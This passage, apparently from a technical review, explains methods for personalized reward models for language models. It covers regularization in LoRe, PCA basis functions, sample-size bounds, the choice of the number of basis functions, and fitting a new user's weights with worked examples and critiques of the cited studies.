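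This can happen because LoRe can have more parameters than training comparisons. The 200 users supplied about 27,000 comparisons for training, and with K = 8, LoRe has about 34,000 parameters to train. A model with that many parameters can often fit even random answers. With K = 1, it has only 4,096 useful parameters, and Eldagla and colleagues found that its held-out accuracy was then within half a percentage point of the original reward model's. Its accuracy fell further below the original model's as they added basis functions.

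The simplex constraint does not help with this, because it limits the size of the user weights but not the numbers in A. Those can still grow without bound, and larger scores make the model more confident about the choices it has memorized.

Eldagla and colleagues limit the size of the rewards directly. They write each user's weights as w_u = w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is common to everybody and δ_u is the user's personal deviation. They then add two penalties to the average loss over all comparisons:

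λ_pop ‖Aᵀw̄‖² + λ_δ (1/N) Σ_u ‖Aᵀδ_u‖².

The vector Aᵀw̄ acts as a last layer that all N users share, and Aᵀδ_u is the change made to it for user u. The penalties apply to these products, so halving the weights and doubling A leaves the penalties unchanged, which avoids the weakness of PReF's penalty. Eldagla and colleagues tried strengths from 0.001 to 10 for each penalty. The combination with the best validation accuracy was 0.01 for the common part and 10 for the deviations, which strongly discourages differences between users.

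They attribute the gap between the two models to regularization, the general name for such penalties. That is probably right, given how LoRe's accuracy fell as K grew, but the models differ in other ways that could also contribute. Theirs also allows negative weights, counts every comparison equally and stops training when validation results no longer improve. Bose and colleagues choose K by cross-validation, which might have picked a small value here and avoided some of the loss in accuracy. The figures show that LoRe can overfit badly at a fixed K, so a developer who uses it should at least compare training and held-out accuracy before trusting the basis functions.

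### Basis functions without user identities

Most collections of comparisons do not record who made each choice. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose Decomposed Reward Models, a method for such data. They used about 550,000 comparisons, some judged by people and some by GPT models.

For each comparison, Luo and colleagues subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one to get a vector z. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which these vectors vary the most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction v_k gives one basis function, φ_k(x, y) = v_k · e(x, y), where e(x, y) is the embedding. There are as many directions as numbers in the embedding, and Luo and colleagues keep the first 100. The method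 doesn't need gradient descent, so starting values and local minima are not an issue.

To fit a new user, the method calculates the average logistic loss of each basis function by itself on that user's comparisons, and makes the function's weight proportional to e^(−loss). A function that correctly predicts every choice with high confidence has a loss near 0, while one that is no better than a coin flip has a loss of at least 0.69, so it gets at most half as much weight.

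Luo and colleagues justify the method by relating it to the Bradley–Terry model. They look for the single direction v that best predicts the choices, with a penalty λ‖v‖² on its length. They shift the vectors z so that their average is zero, and approximate 1 − σ(t) by 1/2 + bt for small t. The best direction must then satisfy

b Q v = 2λ v,

where Q is the covariance matrix of the vectors z. The directions that principal component analysis finds are the eigenvectors of Q, meaning the vectors that Q only stretches or shrinks, so v would have to be one of them. Luo and colleagues say that the connection is approximate.

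Because b is −1/4, λ is positive, and a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the only solution is v = 0, which is not a direction. The underlying reason is that reversing every person's choice would turn each z into −z and leave Q unchanged. Principal component analysis would therefore find the same directions for a population with the opposite tastes. Those directions reflect how responses differ from each other, and carry almost no information about which ones people prefer.

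The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Luo and colleagues tested it on a dataset that groups comparisons by the quality being judged, such as humor or scientific rigor, and treated each of five qualities as a new user with five comparisons. With embeddings from a small reward model based on Gemma, their method averaged an accuracy of 0.900, compared with 0.714 for a single reward function trained on the same 550,000 comparisons.

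But they also tried replacing the principal components with random directions, and the better of two kinds of random direction reached 0.848, about 70% of the improvement. With embeddings from a larger model based on Llama, the improvement was smaller, from 0.844 to 0.931, and random directions gave about a third of it. So the principal components are better than random directions, but a good part of the benefit comes from having 100 different functions and a few comparisons to choose between them. Both sets of embeddings came from models that had already learned from human choices, which may be how information about people's preferences got into the components.

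Without user identities, a method can't determine which differences between responses people disagree about. Responses may vary a lot in length even if everybody wants the same length, and length would then be one of the first components. A religious and a secular message of condolence might differ in only a few words, so that difference could end up in a much later component even if people disagree about which they prefer.

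Pooled choices also don't show which tastes go together. Suppose two populations are each split evenly over whether replies should be short and whether they should be warm. In the first, everyone who wants short replies also wants warm ones, and everyone who wants long replies wants cool ones. In the second, the two tastes are unrelated. If each pair of responses differs in only one of these qualities, the pooled choices split 50–50 in both populations. If the data show who made each choice, fitting a model with signed weights can reveal that one basis function is enough for the first population, while the second needs two.

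Barreto and colleagues need only an arbitrary number for each rater, with no name or other personal details. This is easy to record when the data are new, because whoever collects the comparisons normally has it already.

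## How many people, comparisons and basis functions are needed

Building a personal reward model requires choosing how many people to ask, how many comparisons to collect from each, and how many basis functions (K) to use. K also affects how many comparisons every later user has to provide. Theory is fairly clear about how these numbers trade off, but much less useful for choosing their values.

### Many raters or many comparisons each

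Barreto and colleagues proved a bound that bears on how to divide a budget of comparisons. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from the population, make n comparisons each. Take a model that predicts a choice from the user and the pair of responses. Let L_S be its average loss on these mn comparisons, and L its average loss over the whole population. (The loss here is the logistic loss, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.) Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

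|L − L_S| ≤ (1/3m) [ g + √( g² + 18 g m (V_within/n + V_between) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

The loss on the training comparisons is close to the loss on everyone. How close depends on m, n and two variances. V_within is how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, averaged over people. V_between is how much average loss differs between people, so it is large if the model predicts some people well and others badly.

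Extra comparisons from the same raters reduce only the V_within term. If a developer asks 20 people, those 20 may be easier or harder to predict than most, and more comparisons from them cannot correct for that. So the bound approaches a positive constant as n grows with m fixed. Increasing m brings the bound to zero in proportion to 1/√m, even if n is 1.

For example, suppose the budget is 10,000 comparisons, V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05:

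| Raters | Comparisons each | Bound on the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |

The bound is seven times larger with 100 raters than with 10,000, and even unlimited comparisons from those 100 would barely reduce it. The inequality used in the proof somewhat overstates the difference. The standard deviation of L_S is √((V_within/n + V_between)/m), which is 0.0022 for 10,000 raters and 0.0102 for 100, so the typical error is four to five times larger with 100 raters.

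Barreto and colleagues conclude that the best use of a fixed budget is to recruit as many raters as possible and ask each for one comparison, though they accept that this may not be feasible.

This bound applies to a model chosen before seeing the data. A similar bound holds for a model chosen by training, but g then also grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have picked. The paper's general estimate of that number is too large to use for calculating dataset size.

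### Why one comparison per person is not enough

If every rater makes only one comparison, the data can't show which basis functions are good. Each rater in the training data has K weights, and one comparison hardly constrains them. As long as the basis functions give the two responses different scores, some set of weights brings the predicted probability of the rater's choice as close to 1 as we like. Training can therefore bring the loss close to zero with almost any basis functions.

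If the vectors of score differences are linearly independent, some set of weights will fit all of a person's choices in up to K comparisons. This is because K equations in K unknowns have a solution. In that case, a person's choices can't count against a set of basis functions until comparison K + 1. A penalty on large weights helps a little, because it favors basis functions that fit the choices with small weights. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (2023) studies the general version of this problem, in which many tasks share a linear representation and each has its own linear classifier. It bounds both the number of tasks and the number of samples per task.

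This is consistent with Barreto and colleagues' bound, which covers how well the training loss estimates the population's loss for a given model, not whether training will find a good model. To cover unseen users, they suggest treating the fitting of weights as part of the model, so that before predicting a person's choice, the model fits the weights to several other comparisons from that person. But each rater then has to supply enough comparisons to fit K weights, in addition to the original one.

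Collecting one comparison per person can even be misleading about which response has the higher average reward. Suppose 60% of people score response A two points above B, and the other 40% score B four points above A. B's average reward is 0.4 points higher, but A wins 54% of single comparisons. Asking more people once each only makes the 54% estimate more precise. If each person repeats the comparison, we can learn that B's supporters pick B 98% of the time, while A's supporters pick A 88% of the time. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repetitions are needed to rank language models by their average utility to users.

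### Guarantees for each user's reward

Park and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on language models, bounded a quantity closer to what a user cares about. They compared the reward that a user would get from an ideally personalized language model with the reward from one trained on the learned factorized reward. Suppose the basis functions are a linear layer on embeddings of length D. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a further factor of √K that may be an artifact of the proof, the gap is at most of the order of

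√( K(1 + D/m) / n ).

K(1 + D/m) is the number of parameters per rater: the DK numbers in the shared layer divided among m raters, plus K weights for each. With D = 4,096 and K = 8, it falls as follows:

| Raters | Parameters per rater |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 336 |
| 1,000 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 11 |
| Unlimited | 8 |

A separate last layer for each person would have 4,096 parameters. The number of comparisons needed from each rater should be roughly proportional to these figures, but the constants are unknown, so the figures don't give actual numbers of comparisons. With more raters, each one needs to provide fewer comparisons for learning the shared basis functions, but just as many for learning their own weights. Halving the gap takes four times as many comparisons because of the square root.

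Park and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no method can achieve a gap smaller than the order of √(K/n), so the part of the gap due to estimating a user's own weights is unavoidable. Nearly the same upper bound holds for an unseen user who supplies n comparisons after training. Together with the argument about single comparisons, these results suggest recruiting many raters and asking each for some multiple of K comparisons.

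The guarantees assume that everyone's reward factorizes exactly, that the raters' weights together cover all K dimensions, and that only one set of functions fits, apart from rotations. The weights have to cover every dimension because a new user might care about any combination of the functions. If every rater's weights were multiples of the same vector, the comparisons would provide information about only one combination. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) argues that user diversity is necessary and sufficient for personalized alignment, but it too assumes an exact shared representation with linear weights.

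Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, relax the assumption of exactness. They start from an existing reward model and give user u the parameter change BW_u, where the matrix B is common to everyone and W_u is personal. The true rewards need not have this form. Instead, the guarantee includes an error of the order of

(Σ_tail / m)^(1/4),

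where Σ_tail is the sum of the squared singular values that a rank-K approximation of everyone's true parameter changes leaves out. If K shared directions describe people perfectly, this term is zero. Otherwise it remains however many comparisons people make, and the fourth root makes it shrink slowly: a leftover of 0.0001 per user still contributes 0.1, before constants. The guarantee for one particular user has an extra term for how badly the approximation fits that person, so someone with unusual tastes may gain little.

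The added flexibility also requires more data, because W_u has K rows and as many columns as the layer it modifies. With K = 8 and 4,096 columns, it contains 32,768 numbers instead of 8.

Liu and colleagues say that users benefit from being similar, while Park and colleagues assume that users are diverse. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because both results improve as the K-th singular value grows. Ideally, people differ a lot along the K shared dimensions and as little as possible in other ways.

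*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) considers groups of users instead of individuals. It assumes that the developer knows each user's group, and that each group's true reward is linear in a known embedding, with simplex weights on K shared directions. If each group has a separate reward model, the bound on that model's error shrinks with the square root of the group's number of comparisons. The bound for the shared model shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons across all groups. For a group that supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, this would make the error bound ten times smaller.

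The bound can't hold for every group as stated, because it doesn't depend on the group's own comparisons and so would imply accurate rewards even for a group that had made none. Pooling the data can help learn the shared directions, but a group's weights on them still have to be learned from its own choices.

Their experiments with simulated groups fit this more modest claim. In one experiment, on school mathematics problems, a minority liked elaborate step-by-step explanations. When the minority made up 1% of the data, sharing raised its average score from 0.239 to 0.310 compared with separate reward models. At 20%, sharing lowered the score from 0.296 to 0.270. In another experiment, on writing film reviews, sharing helped at every proportion tested, up to 20%. So sharing helps people most when they have little data of their own, and can hurt once they have enough.

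### A simulation with known tastes

Barreto and colleagues tested RFM on UltraFeedback with simulated users whose tastes they knew exactly. These users liked or disliked 13 features of a response. Six describe its surface: its length, average sentence length, average word length, and shares of vowels, punctuation and alliteration. Four are its shares of adjectives, adverbs, verbs and nouns. The last three are its shares of words that are synonyms, antonyms or repetitions of words in the prompt.

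Each user liked or disliked each of 13 features, which gives 8,192 possible combinations. A user always chose the response with the higher total, counting liked features as positive and disliked ones as negative. These users never contradicted themselves, so a perfect model would predict all their choices. RFM had no access to the features and had to learn its own basis functions from the choices.

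Each user liked any given feature with probability p. Users disagreed most at p = 0.5, and almost everyone had the same tastes when p was near 1. The standard setting had 60 raters, p = 0.7, and 30 comparisons from each new user. The researchers measured accuracy on 500 unseen users, using pairs not in the training data, and averaged five runs.

Accuracy on unseen users rose when the number of raters increased from 20 to 100, as the theory predicts. But each rater made about the same number of comparisons, so the total number of comparisons also grew about fivefold. The experiment therefore doesn't test the claim that a fixed number of comparisons is better spread across more raters.

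Disagreement between users reduced the shared reward model's accuracy much more than RFM's, which barely fell if RFM had at least 32 basis functions. Both models became less accurate when the raters came from a population with a different p from the test users, and the shared model's accuracy again fell far more.

With 32 basis functions, RFM's accuracy depended on the new user's comparisons like this:

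| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy on unseen users |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The shared reward model reached 62.6% with no comparisons from the user, so personalization made predictions worse with five comparisons or fewer. It breaks even somewhere between five and ten, although the sudden jump in accuracy there is odd. The researchers added the results for one, three and five comparisons as an extension, and perhaps some detail of the procedure differed. The figure for 30 comparisons is also uncertain by about 8 points either way. Even with 90 comparisons, RFM mispredicted a fifth of the choices. These users were perfectly consistent, so the errors must come from the basis functions or the fitted weights.

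Barreto and colleagues also compared RFM with other methods that had ten comparisons from each new user:

| Method | Accuracy on unseen users |
| --- | --- |
| RFM, 32 basis functions | 70.5% |
| Shared reward model with its last layer refitted | 62.9% |
| Park and colleagues' method, 3-layer network | 55.4% |
| Park and colleagues' method, 5-layer network | 52.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro or GPT-4o, shown the ten choices | About 50% |

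Refitting the last layer did not improve on the unchanged shared model. This is partly because the features were learned without rater identities and 1,024 weights are hard to fit to ten comparisons, but the training settings may also have contributed. The refitting used the same very small learning rate as RFM, and each user's comparisons appeared about 384 times in total, so the layer's weights may have barely changed.

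Barreto and colleagues tested a version of Park and colleagues' method in which a small network on top of frozen Gemma had to learn its functions together with the new users' weights. They suspect that the network had too many parameters for so little data, but even 100 comparisons per user raised its accuracy to only about 57%.

The failure of the prompted language models is the least convincing result. The models were instructed to act as impartial judges and be as objective as possible. Their prompt included the ten earlier choices as examples of the task, with no explanation that these came from one person whose tastes the models should predict. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the models applied their own standards, which have little to do with vowels or alliteration. In a test with a simulated user who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini scored 63% without examples and 62% with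 ten. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones with a clearer prompt could do much better.

A somewhat more realistic test used existing reward models in place of users, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. Each took a turn as the new user while the rest served as raters. With 50 comparisons from the new user, RFM matched or beat both the shared model and the refitted one in most cases. That is encouraging for so few raters, but the researchers had removed every pair on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test contained much more disagreement than the original data.

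### Choosing the number of basis functions

Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of basis functions in PReF on their simulated PRISM participants, with 40 comparisons from each new user. Predictions improved as the number rose to about six, but very little after that. They used six for PRISM and eight for Attributes, whose users differ along seven pairs of opposite traits.

Shenfeld and colleagues also noticed that the singular values of the choice matrix, which are the entries of S in PReF's decomposition, fall steeply when plotted from largest to smallest, then flatten out at about the sixth value. They suggest using this bend, called the elbow, to choose K without training a model for every candidate value.

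The components beyond the elbow are mostly noise. In a full matrix of 1,000 users and 1,000 pairs, random choices coded as +½ and −½ would produce singular values of up to about 32, and a weak dimension of taste can disappear among them. Doubling both the users and the pairs doubles the singular value of a real dimension but raises the noise by only about 40%. The elbow therefore shows how many dimensions can be detected with this much data, and a larger dataset might justify a larger K.

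A larger K lets the model describe people more precisely, but it makes each new user costlier to fit. Suppose that the score differences on each basis function have variance 1 and are unrelated to those on the others. A comparison is most informative when its outcome is a toss-up, and even then n comparisons leave each fitted weight with a variance of about 4/n. The errors in the K weights add up, so the predicted score difference for a new pair has an error variance of about

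4K / n.

With K = 6 basis functions and n = 40 comparisons, the variance is 0.6, so the standard deviation is 0.77. That is already large, given that a score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference. With K = 12, the standard deviation rises to 1.1, and the user would have to make 80 comparisons to bring it back to 0.77.

By the same reasoning, another basis function is worth including only if it accounts for more than about 4/n of the variance in users' score differences, where n is the number of comparisons per user. The threshold is 0.1 with 40 comparisons and 0.4 with ten, so a developer who expects ten comparisons from each user would probably want fewer than the six functions that worked with 40.

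Extra functions do less harm when a penalty keeps the weights near typical values, since weights that the data can't determine then stay close to a sensible guess. Fitting in a limited number of small steps has a similar effect. This is probably why RFM could use 32 basis functions with only ten comparisons, which are far too few to determine 32 weights. RFM also had more differences between users to capture, because its simulated users had 13 independent likes and dislikes, whereas GPT-4o may have based the choices of the PRISM participants on a few facts in their profiles.

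Neither number is a good default for real people, because LoRe's held-out accuracy on Community Alignment fell as K grew. A safer way to choose K is to test several values on people left out of training, using only as many comparisons per person as the model will have in use.

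## Fitting a new user's weights from a few comparisons

Once training has settled the basis functions, a new user adds only K unknown numbers to the model. Each comparison from this user supplies a list of K score differences,

d_i = φ(x_i, chosen response) − φ(x_i, rejected response),

and the system looks for the weights w that minimize

Σ_i log(1 + e^(−w·d_i)) + (β/2)‖w‖².

Here w·d_i is the weighted sum of the differences, so the first term is the familiar logistic loss. The second term is a penalty on large weights, and β sets its strength. Statisticians call this penalized logistic regression. The objective is convex, and the penalty gives it exactly one minimum. PReF fits new users this way. (In their paper, Shenfeld and colleagues print the penalty with a plus sign in a formula to be maximized, which would favor huge weights, but the curvature matrix they give a little later has the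 right sign.)

### A worked example

Take the two basis functions from before, concision and warmth, and a new user, Carla, who makes four choices:

| Comparison | Concision, chosen minus rejected | Warmth, chosen minus rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 |

Let β be 0.25. Newton's method replaces the objective with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the current weights, then jumps to the bottom of that quadratic. Start from w = (0, 0), where the model gives even odds on every pair. Each comparison then pushes the weights by half of its difference, and the total push is

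½ [(1, 0) + (1, −1) + (1, 1) + (0, −1)] = (1.5, −0.5).

The curvature matrix is

H = ¼ Σ_i d_i d_iᵀ + βI.

The squared concision differences add up to 3, as do the squared warmth differences. The cross terms cancel because comparison 2 contributes −1 and comparison 3 contributes +1. So H is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and the step H⁻¹(1.5, −0.5) is (1.5, −0.5). These are Carla's weights after one step. Carla seems to like concision and slightly dislike warmth. With more steps, the weights would converge to (1.82, −0.68).

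Suppose that in a fifth pair, the first response is more concise by 1 and warmer by 2. Its score advantage is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so Carla should choose it with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. The fully converged weights give 0.61.

The penalty matters even in this tiny example. The weights (1.5, −0.5) get all four choices right, so each doubling of the weights makes all four more probable. Without a penalty, the weights would grow without limit.

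Reversing one answer changes the sign of its difference. H stays the same, because the signs cancel in d_i d_iᵀ, and the weights after one step move by exactly the difference in question:

| Answer reversed | Weights | Probability of the first response in the fifth pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.62 |
| 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.38 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.82 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1.5) | 0.08 |
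| 4 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.92 |

One changed answer can move the prediction almost anywhere, and such changes are common. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* seem to have picked their usual side only about 71% of the time when their preference was slight. At that rate, the chance that at least one of four answers differs from the person's usual choice is 1 − 0.71⁴, or about 75%.

The matrix H also gives a rough measure of this uncertainty. Its inverse approximates the variances of the fitted weights, so each of Carla's weights has a standard deviation of about 1. For the fifth pair, the predicted advantage of 0.5 has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5 and a standard deviation of 2.2. One standard deviation either way covers probabilities from about 0.15 to 0.94. (PReF uses the same matrix to choose which comparison to ask about next.)

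### What to assume about someone who has said little

Using the penalty amounts to assuming that each of a user's weights comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/β. Under this assumption, minimizing the objective above gives Carla's most probable weights given her answers. With β = 0.25, the distribution's standard deviation is 2.

If the prior on a user's weights has a mean of zero, the model treats a user who has made no comparisons as indifferent between all responses and gives even odds on every pair. This is a poor guess for nearly everyone, because most people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. A shared reward model would already capture that preference.

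Models with the simplex constraint cannot set all weights to zero, because the weights must sum to one. The natural neutral choice is uniform weights of 1/K. For Carla, these would be (0.5, 0.5), which give the first response in her fifth pair a 0.82 probability of winning. Uniform weights make sense if the designers chose the basis functions, put them on the same scale, and have no reason to favor any. They mean much less for learned functions. For example, if training has produced a function v and its opposite −v, uniform weights on the two cancel out, and the model again predicts indifference.

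The third option is to center the penalty on the population average. It becomes (β/2)‖w − w̄‖², where w̄ holds the average weights of the seen users, so a person who has given no answers gets roughly the prediction of a shared model. Suppose that people on average like warmth and don't care about concision, so that w̄ = (0, 1). Before any answers, the model would give the first response in the fifth pair a probability of 0.88, compared with 0.50 for a penalty centered on zero. After Carla's four answers, the probabilities would be 0.75 and 0.61, which is still a noticeable difference but a much smaller one.

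The best value of β depends on how much people differ. If weights vary around the average with variance s², β should be 1/s², so the penalty should be strong when people have similar tastes. In practice, developers try several values. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) did this with the factorized reward for image generation. The study used 631 people's choices between pairs of AI-generated images to fit each person's weights on 50 learned functions that score visual qualities. Held-out accuracy was best, at 77.3%, with a weak penalty (β = 0.06 in the notation used here), and fell to 74.7% with β = 2. These values of β depend on the scale of the scores and wouldn't carry over to another model.

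The loss should be a sum over the person's comparisons, as it is here and in Bai and colleagues' formula, so that the penalty counts for less as the person answers more. If the program averages the loss instead and keeps β fixed, it pulls someone with 500 comparisons towards the average as strongly as someone with five.

Bai and colleagues estimated the population average and the personal deviations together. They compared this with fitting a common vector first, then fitting each person's weights separately with a pull towards that vector. Joint fitting was more accurate by 1.1 percentage points for people with 21 to 30 training pairs and by 0.7 points for those with 31 to 60. It made no difference for people with 11 to 20 pairs, although one would expect it to help them most. Since both versions use a common vector, the test doesn't measure how much better it is to pull weights towards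 the population average than towards zero.

The population average is a poor estimate of a new user's weights when opinion is polarized. If half of the population has a weight of 2 on some function and the other half has −2, the average is 0, which is nobody's weight. A prior with peaks at 2 and −2 would do much better. If the user then chose a response that scores one point higher on that function than the alternative, the probability that they belong to the first half would rise from 0.5 to σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

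### Learning where to start

Another option is to search for the starting weights from which a small adjustment works best, rather than starting from the average. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *One Adapts to Any* with a method called Meta Reward Modeling, which is based on an older technique, model-agnostic meta-learning. The method treats each user as a separate small learning problem and learns the starting weights by solving such problems during training.

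Training has an inner and an outer loop. The program splits each seen user's comparisons into a small support set, with 10% of them, and a query set with the rest. In the inner loop it takes the common starting weights w_0 and makes one gradient step on the support set:

w_u = w_0 − α ∇L_u(w_0).

L_u is the logistic loss on the user's support set and α is the step size. In the outer loop, the program measures the loss of the adjusted weights w_u on the query set and changes both w_0 and the basis functions to reduce it. If a user has 100 comparisons, with ten in the support set and 90 in the query set, this trains the program to predict a new user's next 90 choices from their first ten. For a new user, the program starts from the learned w_0 and takes one or a few gradient steps on that person's comparisons.

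There is no explicit penalty, but if we ignore curvature, a single step of size α gives the same weights as a penalty of strength β = 1/α on the distance from w_0. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues set α to 0.001, which corresponds to a β of 1,000. In Carla's case, one such step from zero would give weights of (0.0015, −0.0005). The optimizer they use, Adam, rescales its steps, but its first step also changes each weight by only about 0.001. A change this small would affect a prediction much only if the basis functions produced very large score differences. Training can enlarge those differences, and Cai and colleagues find that accuracy rises as new users supply more comparisons, so the adjustment has some effect. Still, much of the method's success on PRISM could come from a better shared model.

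The other new element is an emphasis on people whom the model fits badly. Within each batch, the program multiplies user u's query loss L by

σ( (L − q) / γ ),

where q is a threshold that separates the hardest users from the rest. Cai and colleagues put half of the users above the threshold and set γ to 0.5. If a batch has two users with losses of 0.5 and 0.9 and the threshold falls halfway between them, the multipliers are 0.40 and 0.60, so the harder user counts one and a half times as much.

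Emphasizing users with high loss is meant to help people with unusual tastes, whom ordinary training neglects in favor of the majority. But a user's loss can also be high because they answer inconsistently. The model can't learn anything from someone who chooses at random, and the emphasis would give that person extra influence over everybody's basis functions.

Cai and colleagues removed each element in turn to measure its contribution. On PRISM, the full method correctly predicted 64.9% of unseen users' choices. Accuracy fell to 63.1% without the learned starting weights and to 64.5% without the emphasis. The 0.4-point drop from removing the emphasis is about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

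They also report accuracy for the tenth of unseen users whose choices the model predicted worst, which was 37.9% with the emphasis and 37.2% without. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, but luck could explain nearly all of this low accuracy. Suppose the model has a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly for every user, and each user has nine test comparisons, about the number in another study's version of PRISM. The unluckiest tenth would then average 37% accuracy, even though the model serves everyone equally well. So we can't learn much from these figures about whether the emphasis helps people with unusual tastes.

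The experiments used only two basis functions, and adding more made no noticeable difference. This keeps the fitting problem small, but it leaves little evidence of how well the method would fit a dozen weights.

### Comparisons as Gaussians

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* describes variational reward factorization (VRF), which computes a user's weights without fitting them. A neural network takes the user's comparisons as input, and a formula converts its output into the weights.

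The network takes one comparison at a time. Its input consists of the average of the two responses' embeddings, which reflects what the comparison is about, and their difference, which reflects what the user preferred. Its output is a Gaussian distribution in a space of 64 dimensions, with a mean μ_i for the user's apparent position and a standard deviation σ_i for how uncertain this position is. VRF then multiplies the Gaussians together. In each dimension, the combined mean and variance are

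μ_u = Σ_i (μ_i / σ_i²) / Σ_i (1 / σ_i²), σ_u² = 1 / Σ_i (1 / σ_i²).

If one comparison suggests a position of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and another suggests 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the combined position is 1.4 because the more certain comparison counts four times as much.

The same space also contains K Gaussians that all users share, one for each basis function, which VRF learns in training. The distance between the user's Gaussian and the k-th shared one is

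W_k² = ( ‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖σ_u − σ_k‖² ) / 64,

known as the squared Wasserstein distance, here averaged over the dimensions. The user's weight on function k is proportional to e^(−W_k²/t), where t is a constant, so the weights are positive and sum to one. A new user therefore gets weights that resemble those of seen users who made similar choices, even after a single comparison.

The variance σ_u² doesn't reflect whether a user's comparisons agree with each other, because its formula contains no μ_i. A user whose two comparisons point in opposite directions therefore looks as predictable as one whose comparisons agree, if the network's uncertainty about each individual comparison is the same. The distance formula also matches uncertain users to shared Gaussians that are similarly wide, which isn't the same as moving them towards the population average.

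VRF uses a different quantity to make its predictions more cautious. Let m be the user's weighted average of the score differences between two responses, and s² the weighted variance of those differences across the basis functions. The probability of choosing the first response is about

σ( m / √(1 + πs²/8) ).

If two functions with equal weights have differences of 3 and −1, then m = 1 and s² = 4, and the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.65. So the probability moves closer to 0.5 when the basis functions disagree. But s² doesn't depend on how many comparisons were used to fit the weights. If a hundred comparisons show that a user cares equally about both qualities, their predictions are still adjusted as much as those of a new user with the same weights.

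The paper tests whether VRF's probabilities are well calibrated, which means that choices to which the model gives a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time. It groups the predictions into ten bins by their probability and averages the gap between predicted and actual frequency. Here are the gaps in percentage points, with those of a shared reward model for comparison:

| Data | Shared reward model | VRF |
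| --- | --- | --- |
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| PRISM | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 training comparisons per seen user | 13.5 | 7.6 |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 training comparisons per seen user | 11.6 | 12.2 |

The improvement on PRISM is large, and the slight worsening in the last row is well within the variation between runs. The test does not show where the improvement comes from. An overconfident shared model can be corrected without any information about individual users, by dividing all its scores by one suitable number. A comparison with a shared model corrected this way, or with PReF, would have better shown how much treating users as Gaussians helps.

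VRF is also fast, though I would not choose it for its speed. Computing a new PRISM user's weights took 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for PAL, LoRe and PReF, which all fit the weights by gradient descent. For a million users, that is ten minutes instead of about 23 to 32 hours. These times exclude the language model's pass over the user's comparisons, which all four methods need.

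Newton's method takes only a few steps like the one for Carla, and with eight weights and ten comparisons, an ordinary processor can also do them in well under a millisecond.

### Keeping a distribution over the weights

Bayesian statistics offers a more direct way to keep track of uncertainty. It starts with a prior distribution over the possible weights, multiplies it by the probability that each set of weights gives to the user's choices, and rescales to get the posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each set of weights is after the comparisons. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Missing Coefficients* with a method called Bayesian Pairwise Merging, where "merging" refers to how they build a personalized model from the weights. They chose the reward functions themselves, such as measures of a story's coherence or imagery, and use 16 to 29 of them, depending on the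 task.

The weights obey the simplex constraint, and a separate number T describes how consistently the person chooses:

P(first response preferred) = σ( w·d / T ).

A small T means that the person nearly always picks the response with the higher score. T separates consistency from taste, so the size of the weights doesn't have to express how consistent the person is. T is also necessary here because Shen and colleagues rescale each d so that its largest entry is 1 or −1. Without T, every probability would fall between 0.27 and 0.73.

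Suppose there are two functions with weights (a, 1 − a), every a between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at first, and T is fixed at 0.5. The expected value of a starts at 0.5. The user then chooses a response that is better by 1 on the first function and worse by 1 on the second. This choice is more likely the closer a is to 1, so the expected value rises to 0.64. A maximum-likelihood fit, which has no prior, would set a to 1. With 29 weights there is no simple formula, so the method draws random samples from the posterior and uses their average as the user's weights.

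Shen and colleagues checked the posterior with simulated users. They drew true values from the prior, simulated choices, and computed an interval for each weight (divided by T) that should contain the true value 90% of the time:

| Method | Coverage, 10 comparisons | Coverage, 25 comparisons | Average width, 10 comparisons | Average width, 25 comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian Pairwise Merging | 88.9% | 89.2% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
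| Prior alone, ignoring all choices | 89.8% | 89.9% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Maximum likelihood, refitted to resampled data | 53.1% | 61.6% | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| Penalized logistic regression, using H⁻¹ | 99.9% | 99.7% | 3.1 | 2.8 |

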